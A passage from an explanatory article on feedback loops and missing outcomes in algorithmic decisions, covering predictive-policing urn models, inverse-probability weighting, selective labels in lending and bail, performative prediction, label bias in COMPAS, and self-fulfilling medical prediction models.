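For rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, *g* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.2. The formula gives *p* = (0.2 − √0.03) / 0.1, which is 26.8%, whereas a proportional split would give A 33.3%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on officers' finds | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 31.0% |
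| 0.5 | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% |
| 1 (finds only) | 0% |

When crime rates differ, reports reduce the distortion but remove it completely only if the department ignores what its officers find. If the rates are equal, any weight on reports pulls the share back to 50%, and the influence of the starting data fades.

This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate however heavily police patrol their district. Ensign and colleagues make the same assumption about emergency calls in their follow-up paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), and concede that it may not always be accurate. If people call more often when an officer is nearby, patrol levels will distort reports in some of the same ways they distort counts of the crimes police find themselves.

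### Discarding some of the finds

Ensign and colleagues repair the loop by changing the data that go into the model. When an officer finds a crime in one district, the department adds it to the urn only with a probability equal to the share of patrols it is sending to the other district. It keeps a find from A with probability 1 − *p* and a find from B with probability *p*. The average daily additions become:

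- for A: *p* × *λ*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *p*)
- for B: (1 − *p*) × *λ*<sub>B</sub> × *p*

Both lines contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio of the additions is therefore *λ*<sub>A</sub> to *λ*<sub>B</sub>, however the department has divided its patrols.

Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, and that 800 of 1,000 patrols go to A. Officers find 80 crimes in A and 40 in B, which makes A look twice as bad. Under the repair, the department keeps 20% of the finds from A and 80% of those from B, leaving 16 and 32, which matches the true ratio of 1 to 2. The old records stay in the urn, but new finds gradually outnumber them. Starting from 50 finds in A and 40 in B, about 13,000 patrols would bring A's share to 35%, close to the one third that would be proportional to its crime rate. Without the repair, the same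 number of patrols would bring A's share to about 15%, and it would still be falling.

A department that also uses residents' reports should filter only the incidents its patrols find. Residents in both districts report incidents regardless of where patrols go, so the reports are already in the right ratio.

A department can apply this repair to a commercial program without seeing or altering its code, because the department only filters the incidents it feeds in. Ensign and colleagues tried this in a simulation of one such program, PredPol. But filtering throws away information. In the example above, the department discards 72 of its 120 finds.

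### Inverse-probability weighting

The filter is a version of inverse-probability weighting, a much older method from survey statistics that weights each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed. A case with a one-in-five chance of entering the data counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar cases that did not enter.

Let *Y* be the outcome of a case and *π* the chance that the analyst observes it. The case contributes *Y*/*π* to the estimate if observed and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes *π* × *Y*/*π* = *Y*, the same as if the analyst observed every case. The sum of these contributions, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the total across all cases.

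In the example with 800 patrols in A and 200 in B, each find in A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each find in B counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted totals, 100 and 200, are the numbers of crimes the department would expect to find if it sent all 1,000 patrols to A or all 1,000 to B, so they give the true rates of 10% and 20% as well as their ratio. The filter produces the same ratio because its probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, are the two weights multiplied by 0.16.

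That shortcut is exact only for two districts. If three districts have equal crime and get 50%, 30% and 20% of patrols, keeping finds in proportion to the share of patrols sent elsewhere produces additions in the ratio 25 to 21 to 16. Weighting each find by the inverse of its district's patrol share makes the additions equal. If the software accepts only whole incidents, a department could instead keep each find with a probability equal to the smallest patrol share divided by that district's share. In this example, the probabilities are 40%, 67% and 100%.

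*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies the same idea to services that recommend films or products. It describes two users who both like drama, though one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the service happens to recommend drama to both and they rate it highly, it will keep recommending drama and wrongly treat their tastes as the same. Recommending at random would avoid this but make the service much worse. Krauth and colleagues instead weight each rating in training using the probability that the service would have made that recommendation. In their simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

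### What the repair assumes

The repair works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. Weighting corrects for how often they visit a district, but not for what they miss or ignore there. If officers in B overlook half the crimes that officers in A would notice, the repaired urn will settle on a ratio that puts B's crime rate at half its true value.

Every district must also have some chance of a patrol. In the urn model, any district with at least one ball can be drawn. But a department that sends officers only to the highest-ranked district has no finds from the other, so weighting can't produce an estimate for it. Very small chances also make estimates unreliable. If 99% of patrols go to A and the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, then 1,000 patrols produce about 99 finds in A and 2 in B. The filter keeps about three of these finds, so the estimate is right on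 average but could easily be far off in practice. With weighting, each find in B would count 100 times, so one extra find by chance could change the estimate substantially.

Finally, the department must know each district's chance of being drawn. A program that draws districts at random can record this. If commanders override the program, or officers drift to places they consider interesting, the recorded chances will be wrong and so will the weights. Krauth and colleagues note that some earlier corrections for recommendation services needed the overall chance that a user would ever see an item, which takes a long period of data to estimate, but that a service can calculate the chance given everything it has recorded so far.

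The urn model also assumes that crime rates are fixed. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises Bernard Harcourt's argument that predictive policing can suppress crime where police concentrate and increase it where they do not. In the original urn, the drift depends on *λ*<sub>A</sub> − *λ*<sub>B</sub>, so if patrols reduce crime in B and their absence raises it in A, the share stops moving when the two rates become equal. The feedback would then run away completely only if patrols had too little effect on crime to make the rates equal. In Knowles and colleagues' theory of drivers and searches, a similar balance arises for a similar reason. The repair would also behave differently, because the rates it estimates would depend on where the patrols had gone.

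### Should patrols be proportional to crime?

We can say that 26.8% is too low and 33.3% is right only if we have a view about where patrols should go. Ensign and colleagues adopt the goal that a district's share of the police should match its share of the crime. This is a reasonable-sounding choice of objective, but other choices lead to different judgments of the same feedback loop.

If the department only wants to find as many crimes as possible, the runaway loop eventually reaches the best allocation, and the repair prevents it. With fixed crime rates of 10% and 20%, a proportional split finds 16.7 crimes per 100 patrols, while sending every patrol to B finds 20. Renlund presents urns of this type as a simple model of learning, in which actions that have succeeded become more likely. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a review of decision algorithms in law and public policy, would call a loop in factory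 inspections harmful if inspectors visit one factory instead of another that pollutes more often. By that test, sending every patrol to the district with an 11% crime rate is not harmful, but favouring the 10% district for thousands of patrols because of old records would be.

The case for maximising finds depends on the thousandth patrol in B being as productive as the first. In their 2018 follow-up, Ensign and colleagues drop that assumption and let each officer catch at most one crime a day, so extra officers in a quiet district stand idle. The goal is now to minimise uncaught crimes, which a department can't count directly. It can count idle officers, though, and because the total number of officers is fixed, each additional crime caught means one fewer uncaught crime and one fewer idle officer. Minimising idleness therefore also minimises uncaught crimes, and the paper provides an algorithm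 whose average daily shortfall against the best fixed deployment shrinks towards zero.

Other goals concern how police treat people in different places. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, propose that someone who commits a crime should have the same chance of being caught in every district. What this requires depends on how officers find offenders:

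- If officers stop people at random, patrols should be proportional to population, whatever the crime rates. Two districts of 10,000 people would get equal numbers.
- If officers can pick out offenders perfectly and the amount of crime is steady, patrols should be proportional to crime. With 10 offenders in A, 20 in B and 15 officers, sending 5 to A and 10 to B gives every offender a 50% chance of being caught.

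Proportional patrols thus make sense as a fairness rule if police are very good at telling who has committed a crime. The low hit rates in New York's weapon stops suggest that street stops can be closer to random.

Aiming for equal chances can also conflict with making full use of a scarce resource. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, give the example of two villages that share two emergency generators, each able to power one house. In any week, village A has a 40% chance of a storm that cuts off two houses, and village B has a 70% chance of one that cuts off three. Placing both generators in B helps 1.4 houses a week on average, compared with 1.1 if each village gets one, but then nobody in A gets help. They also prove that one allocation can satisfy both goals for some common patterns of demand, if the resource can be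 divided finely enough.

Inverse-probability weighting lets a department estimate crime rates before deciding how to respond to them, though it doesn't determine which goal the department should adopt. The urn rule combines estimation and decision by using one count as both the estimate and the patrol plan. Even when the two steps are separate, if the department sends every patrol to B based on its estimates, it will get no new finds from A and won't discover a later rise in crime there.

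## Theory: learning when rejected cases never show an outcome

A police department that sends no patrols to a district finds no crime there, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the records contain outcomes only for cases that the institution decided one way. Courts learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them, and employers learn how well someone works only after hiring them.

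### Experience corrects only one kind of mistake

Suppose a bank gains $30 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses $70 from each default. It breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, so it lends to any type of applicant it expects to do better than that. At first it believes that 80% of self-employed applicants will repay, when only 60% will, and that 60% of recent graduates will repay, when 80% will. The bank lends to the self-employed, sees the defaults and stops. It never lends to recent graduates, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate for them.

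Every type of applicant the bank still lends to repays more than 70% of the time, as predicted, so an accuracy check on its loans would find nothing wrong. An outcome test can't reveal the bank's mistake about recent graduates either, because an auditor has no loans to them to compare with the others. Even if the bank at first overestimates and underestimates repayment equally often, it will correct the overestimates as it sees borrowers default, but not the underestimates that led it to refuse loans. The bank will tend to make larger early errors about groups for which it starts with little data, so those groups will tend to face more lasting wrongful refusals.

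More data doesn't always help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) consider a bank that starts with a threshold stricter than the best one and, after each round of lending, retrains on the loans it made. They prove that the bank can't reach the best rule, however many times it retrains, if retraining never leads it to accept someone the old rule would have refused. Some common learning methods behave this way because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data.

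Other models make new predictions about refused applicants by extending a pattern found among accepted ones. Kilbertus and colleagues tested this with data on FICO scores, the standard US credit scores. Their simulated bank first lent only to people above a chosen score, then fitted a simple curve to the repayments and used it to make its next decisions. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, these decisions were almost useless, however many loans the bank had observed, because the curve was fitted to people with high scores and was wrong about the rest. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

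### Lending to people the model would refuse

The most direct remedy is exploration, deliberately deciding some cases against the model's current recommendation to learn their outcomes. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank can learn the best rule if its current policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the unequal chances. The bank can still lend to everyone it expects to repay and choose at random only among the rest.

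The proof assumes that the bank's records include everything that affects both the decision and repayment. This holds if software picks the extra borrowers at random, but not if loan officers pick them on a good impression, because those borrowers may repay more often than others with the same records. The estimates also become erratic when applicants have a very small chance of being picked, just as estimates do for rarely patrolled districts.

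Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, objects that this approach ignores the cost of exploration. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 40% chance that recent graduates repay 90% of the time, and a 60% chance that they repay only 50% of the time. On average it expects 66% to repay, which would lose it $4 per loan, or $400 over 100 trial loans. But the trial would almost certainly show which rate is right. If the rate is 90%, each later loan earns $20. There is a 40% chance of this, so the bank gains an average of $8 per later applicant and recovers the cost of the trial after 50 of them.

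Wei works out the best policy for a bank that learns from one loan at a time and values early profits more than later ones. The bank should start with a threshold below its break-even rate, because early loans provide information. Wei shows that the threshold should then rise as results accumulate.

However, this policy can make a wrongful refusal permanent. If the bank makes only 10 trial loans and gives up when seven or fewer borrowers repay, it will wrongly reject a group with a 90% repayment rate about 7% of the time. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) proves that stopping permanently can be the best choice for a bank that discounts the future. A profit-maximising bank may therefore have no financial reason to check whether it is wrong about a group, even if it knows it could be. If the bank cares equally about all future applicants, it should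 always leave everyone some chance of a loan.

### What exploration costs, and who pays

The cost depends on how small a difference the institution needs to detect. Suppose it wants to tell a rate of 5% in one group from a rate of 10% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The standard formula for the number of random cases in each group is:

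*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen confidence and power. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 7.5% rate would take about 1,470 cases per group, because the required number grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If a lender approves only 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it needs 43,000 such applicants in each group to collect 430 outcomes.

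Suppose a lender gains $70 when a borrower repays and loses $930 on a default, so it breaks even at a 7% default rate. It has refused two groups whose true default rates are 5% and 10%. If it lends to 430 people in each, it gains about $8,600 from the first group and loses about $12,900 on the second. It recovers the net loss of $4,300 after 215 more loans to the first group. But about 65 of the original 860 borrowers will have defaulted, and a default can damage a person's credit for years.

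Refusing to explore also harms people, though different ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a default mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. The lender's accounts show the losses from defaults but not those from refusals.

Exploration only requires making the decision that reveals the outcome in some cases that would otherwise be rejected. A court never has to detain someone at random, since detention would not show what that person would have done if released. It would have to release some people it now detains, and one of them might harm someone in a violent crime that detention would have prevented. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin flip, and say that even limited randomness in criminal justice needs a wider ethical debate.

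In policing, the decision that reveals an outcome is to stop someone, which is intrusive. If violation rates were 5% in group A and 10% in group B, making 430 random stops in each group would mean stopping about 800 people who had done nothing wrong. The case for exploration is stronger when the extra decision offers someone an opportunity, as in hiring, or imposes only a small burden, as in some tax audits, and when the institution can cover most of the loss.

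### Learning from lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes human decision-makers have already produced the variation that an experiment would create. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use this to compare a model with human judges, in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. Of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 reoffend. An analyst can then compare the model with the strict judge:

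1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, because the court knows what they did.
2. Use the model to rank them by risk, and remove the 10 it considers riskiest.
3. Count the offenders among the remaining 80. If 8 of the 10 people removed had reoffended, 10 offenders remain, compared with 12 for the strict judge.

The model would do better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method doesn't need a record of everything the judges saw, but it can't test a model that would release more than 90% of defendants. It also works best if the model would detain the same 10 people the lenient judge detained, because their outcomes are missing.

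In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released. No judge releases everyone, so they extrapolate from the lenient judges. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 17%, 20% and 23% among those they release, extending a straight line through these rates to 100% release gives an estimate of 26%.

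Applying this idea to New York City bail judges, Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They built an algorithm that removed this gap and corrected for the missing outcomes. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) was also 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. These results depend on the trend among lenient judges continuing to a 100% release rate. The outcome also includes rearrest, a proxy for reoffending, and the method fills in its missing values without replacing it with a better measure.

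Some other comparisons between judges assume that a stricter judge is stricter with everyone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this assumption can mislead, using imaginary judges who decide whether people were negligent. One judge holds 590 of 1,000 people liable and another holds 510. The first holds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer careful ones, so the two differ mainly in skill. An analyst who treated the difference as 80 borderline cases would draw the wrong conclusion. Arnold and colleagues' method does not need this assumption.

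If decision-makers all refuse the same kind of person, comparing their decisions can't show how those people would have turned out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, explains that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the records are complete. The paper proposes filling the gaps in the data using cases where experts decide consistently. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the method adds their prejudiced judgments to the training data as if they were real outcomes.

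### Bounding the missing outcomes

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a bank lends to 60 of 100 applicants and 54 repay. If it had lent to all 100, the repayment rate would have been between 54%, if none of the 40 refused applicants had repaid, and 94%, if all of them had. The width of this range, 40 percentage points, equals the share of applicants the bank refused.

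The same limit applies to testing a new model. D'Amour recalls advising a microlending company on whether a model could improve on its loan officers. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could check whether the borrower defaulted, but it had no outcomes for applicants whom officers had refused and the model would have accepted. The larger the share of these applicants, the more uncertain the model's performance is. They are also the applicants who matter most if the company wants to expand access to credit.

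Several decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to two officers:

| | Loans per 100 applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Possible repayment rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 57% to 97% |
| Officer 2 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 50% to 85% |
| Both together | | | | 57% to 85% |

Officer 1's cases show that at least 57% of applicants would repay, and officer 2's show that at least 15% would default, so between 57% and 85% would repay. This range is narrower than the one from the more lenient officer's cases alone. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses this reasoning to evaluate a model with data from a randomised trial of two human decision processes.

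More precise answers require stronger assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that an exact answer requires decision-makers to use unrecorded information in a similar way. Bounds on the answer do not require this, and they become tighter when decision-makers treat cases with the same recorded facts differently.

### When predictions change the outcomes

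So far, each applicant's chance of repaying has been fixed, and the bank has only had to discover it. But predictions can also change outcomes. If a bank charges a high interest rate because it predicts default, the rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data they predict, and studied what happens if developers retrain the model each time the data changes.

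Suppose that 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk and charged its lowest rate. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the true default rate. A bank that predicts 10% will see 15% default. It retrains, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%, then predicts 17.5% and sees 18.75%. The predictions approach 20%, where the predicted and actual default rates match. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that predicts 20% here performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

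They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. All three quantities describe how strongly the model and the data react to each other:

- *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- *β* limits how strongly a shift in the data, or in the model, changes the slope of the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises.
- *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its lowest point.

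Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the interest-rate example, with squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If each predicted point added more than one point to the default rate, the predictions would keep rising until they hit a limit. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

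A stable model is not necessarily a good one. At the stable prediction of 20%, the bank's average squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicted 0% for everyone and charged its lowest rate, only 10% would default and the error would fall to 0.10. The 0% prediction is too low, but it leads to fewer defaults and smaller errors. The bank would still abandon it after one round of retraining, because 10% of the latest borrowers would have defaulted.

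Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the stable model is close to the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how weak this guarantee can be. In its example, a model is a single number *θ*, the data take the value *z* = *εθ*, and the loss is −*βθz* + *γθ*²/2. With *β* = *γ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.75, the loss after deployment is −0.25*θ*², where lower is better. Repeated retraining moves *θ* from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and eventually toward 0. The loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and then toward 0, its worst possible value. Each new model fits the latest data better than the last, but performs worse once the bank uses it.

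Miller and colleagues propose that developers estimate how different models would change the data once deployed, then choose a model that will do well on the changed data. To make this estimate, developers need to deploy different models or know a lot about how people react. They are still minimising whatever loss they chose, so if it measures only errors in predicting default, the best model for the bank may not be best for borrowers.

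### Retraining on accepted applicants only

Perdomo and colleagues assume that developers see everyone's outcome after each deployment, but a bank sees only the outcomes of applicants it lends to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on borrowers alone can move a model as far from the right one as its range of settings allows, even if the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

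The proof uses two types of applicant. Type 1 makes up 10% of the population and type 2 the other 90%, and everyone would repay. The model has one setting, *θ*, between 0 and some maximum. Raising *θ* increases type 1's predicted chance of repayment and reduces type 2's by the same amount. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

If the bank saw outcomes for everyone, training would set *θ* to 0, the model would predict 50% for both types, and the bank would lend to everyone. But if the bank starts with any higher setting, it lends only to type 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes *θ* to its maximum. If the maximum is 4, the model now predicts that 98% of type 1 and 2% of type 2 will repay. It is almost perfect for the people it accepts and badly wrong about the other 90%, and further retraining won't correct this. The example is artificial, since most models can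 raise one group's estimate without lowering another's. It proves there is no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary lenders end up this far from the truth.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on real outcomes for accepted applicants and on a pessimistic loss for refused ones. Developers first set upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. They might assume, for example, that a 10-point difference in credit score changes this chance by at most 2 percentage points. If 75% of borrowers with a score of 650 repay, then between 65% and 85% of people with a score of 600 would. For each refused applicant, the developers then use a loss at least as high as the expected loss for any chance within those limits.

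This keeps the error bounded. Suppose the bank saw everyone's outcomes, and let *η* = *εβ*/*γ* be the factor by which each round of retraining would then shrink the distance to a stable model. Let *κ* be the largest gap that missing outcomes can create in one round. If *η* is below 1, the model eventually stays within about *κ*/(1 − *η*) of that stable model. With *η* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.1, that distance is 0.2. The bound is tighter when the bank refuses fewer people and when the limits are narrower. Valdrighi and colleagues have not proved that the retrained model converges, and a stable model may itself be poor.

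They tested the method in a lending simulation based on FICO data, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants. It came closer to the full-information model than any other method they tried, including retraining on borrowers alone. As the bank gathered more cases, the average gap between the upper and lower limits for refused applicants fell to about 8 percentage points. Setting the assumed sensitivity to credit scores 50% too high or too low hardly changed the final loss.

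However, these tests assumed that sensitivity was known, at least roughly. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with a fixed threshold can't learn it from accepted applicants alone. When they estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random. Their method may need much less exploration than directly learning every refused group's repayment rate, but it still needs some evidence about people below the threshold.

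### Checking fairness without all the outcomes

Missing outcomes also distort fairness checks. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank will always seem to pass if it checks only its borrowers. All of them received loans, so the acceptance rate among those who repaid is 100% in each group.

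A bank could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but its estimate of each group's repayment rate would then be off by the group's refusal rate multiplied by the model's average error for refused applicants. Suppose 70% of groups A and B would repay. The bank refuses half of A and underestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 20 points, so it estimates A's overall rate at 60%. It refuses a fifth of B and underestimates the rate of those refused by 5 points, so it estimates B's overall rate at 69%. The bank would wrongly conclude that the groups differ by 9 points. If A's true rate were 79% and the errors stayed the same, the bank would estimate 69% for both groups and miss that A is more creditworthy, even though it refuses A more often.

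Keeping both the measured gap and the difference between the two groups' errors below 2 points guarantees that the true gap is below 4 points. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the errors by reweighting outcomes from all the policies the bank has used, and their algorithm encourages exploration to make these estimates more reliable. In simulations based partly on real data, the algorithm was about as fair as one with access to every outcome.

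Regulators may also want to know whether a lender could have used a fairer model without losing accuracy. Similarly, under US employment law, an employer may have to replace a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve its needs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the fairness–accuracy frontier. A model is on the frontier if any alternative that improves its fairness or its accuracy for either group makes another of these worse.

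When fairness means equal acceptance rates and accuracy means few wrong decisions, a model can be tested without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. If no set of missing outcomes would put the model on the fairness-accuracy frontier, a single alternative can be constructed that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. If some set would put it on the frontier, the test doesn't show whether a better model exists.

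Locating the frontier exactly requires two further assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, those who got loans must be as likely to repay as those who did not. Every kind of applicant must also have had some minimum chance of getting a loan. A lender with a fixed threshold violates the second assumption because it gives applicants below the threshold no chance.

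## Theory: when the outcome itself misleads

Exploration can supply missing outcomes, but it can't correct wrong ones. If officers overlook half of what people in one group are carrying, they will overlook half of it in random searches too. More data also won't help if acting on a prediction causes the predicted result, or if the records accurately measure something the institution should not be maximising.

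### Two explanations for the same hit rates

Suppose the violation in the stops example is carrying contraband. Each recorded hit rate, 5% in group A and 10% in group B, is then the share of stopped people who carry contraband, multiplied by the share of carriers whose contraband officers find. The records contain only the product, so both of these explanations fit:

| | True rate in A | Share found in A | True rate in B | Share found in B | Recorded hit rates |
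|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal searching | 5% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 5% and 10% |
| Unequal searching | 10% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% and 10% |

With ten million more stops, the department would know the two hit rates very precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation was right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for what officers miss, so the department needs a measure from outside its own searches.

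A department with a 7% threshold should stop people in B but not in A if it searched both groups equally, but it has no reason to treat them differently if it searched them unequally. Yet a model that correctly predicted 10% for both groups would then look less accurate on the department's records than one that predicted 5% for A. For this reason, Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An adjustment that seems to make a model less accurate may only make it fit a biased outcome less well.

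### How many hidden offences would change the verdict

The same problem affects tools that courts use to predict reoffending, because developers train and test them on rearrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, write *γ* for the chance that someone who reoffends avoids arrest, which can vary with the person's race, age and record. If police make no false arrests, then:

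Pr(rearrest) = (1 − *γ*) × Pr(reoffence)

Fogliato and colleagues ask how many "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend but avoid arrest, it would take to overturn a conclusion based on arrest data. They don't try to estimate *γ*.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics of the report replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, a property called calibration. Many people attributed the gap in errors solely to a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants.

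Neither defence is reliable if police miss more reoffending by white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that if just 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being caught, COMPAS would have failed a standard calibration test. They also supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to make reoffending equally common in both groups. In most versions of this scenario, the gaps in error rates were larger than the gaps in the recorded data.

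Arrest data can also make a fair score look biased. A score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk when compared with arrests. But it could be calibrated for actual reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders had avoided arrest. In that case, a developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrests might introduce a bias.

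These are worst cases, in which the hidden recidivists have the scores that change the verdict most. That is unlikely, but arrest data alone can't rule it out.

### When an extra predictor makes the model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* explains how trying to make up for a poor label by adding more information about each person can backfire. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first person lives, and for a quarter where the second lives. Suppose also that the average person in this population commits four offences a year, and that a quarter of any difference from that average persists into the next year.

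| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.25 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person than for the second, even though the first will probably commit fewer offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is a smaller mistake.

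For models whose predictions change linearly with the extra feature, the paper proves that leaving the feature out generally reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome if, among people alike on all the other features, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to any of the features, extra information generally helps.

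A developer can check how a feature relates to arrests but not how it relates to undetected crime. The paper illustrates this by simulating reoffending for 25,918 real felony cases from one US county. Adding the arrest location made predictions of reoffending worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The real data could not show which assumption was right.

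### Predictions that come true because people act on them

An accurately recorded outcome can still mislead if the model helped to cause it. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and the high rate may then cause the default. In medicine, this can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst prospects but respond best to radiotherapy, and their early deaths then make the model look accurate.

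Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts survival rates of 70% and 40%. The hospital now treats only patients with a predicted rate above 50%.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
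|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is here the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive to six months, yet the AUC improves because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

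Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
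| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes a common use of prediction, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these people have fewer heart attacks, so the model separates the groups less well and its AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The table's results don't extend directly to models with many features or to hospitals whose doctors already varied their treatment.

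Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration also worsens when a model succeeds. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors act on its warnings and prevent the problem, the model will seem to overestimate risk.

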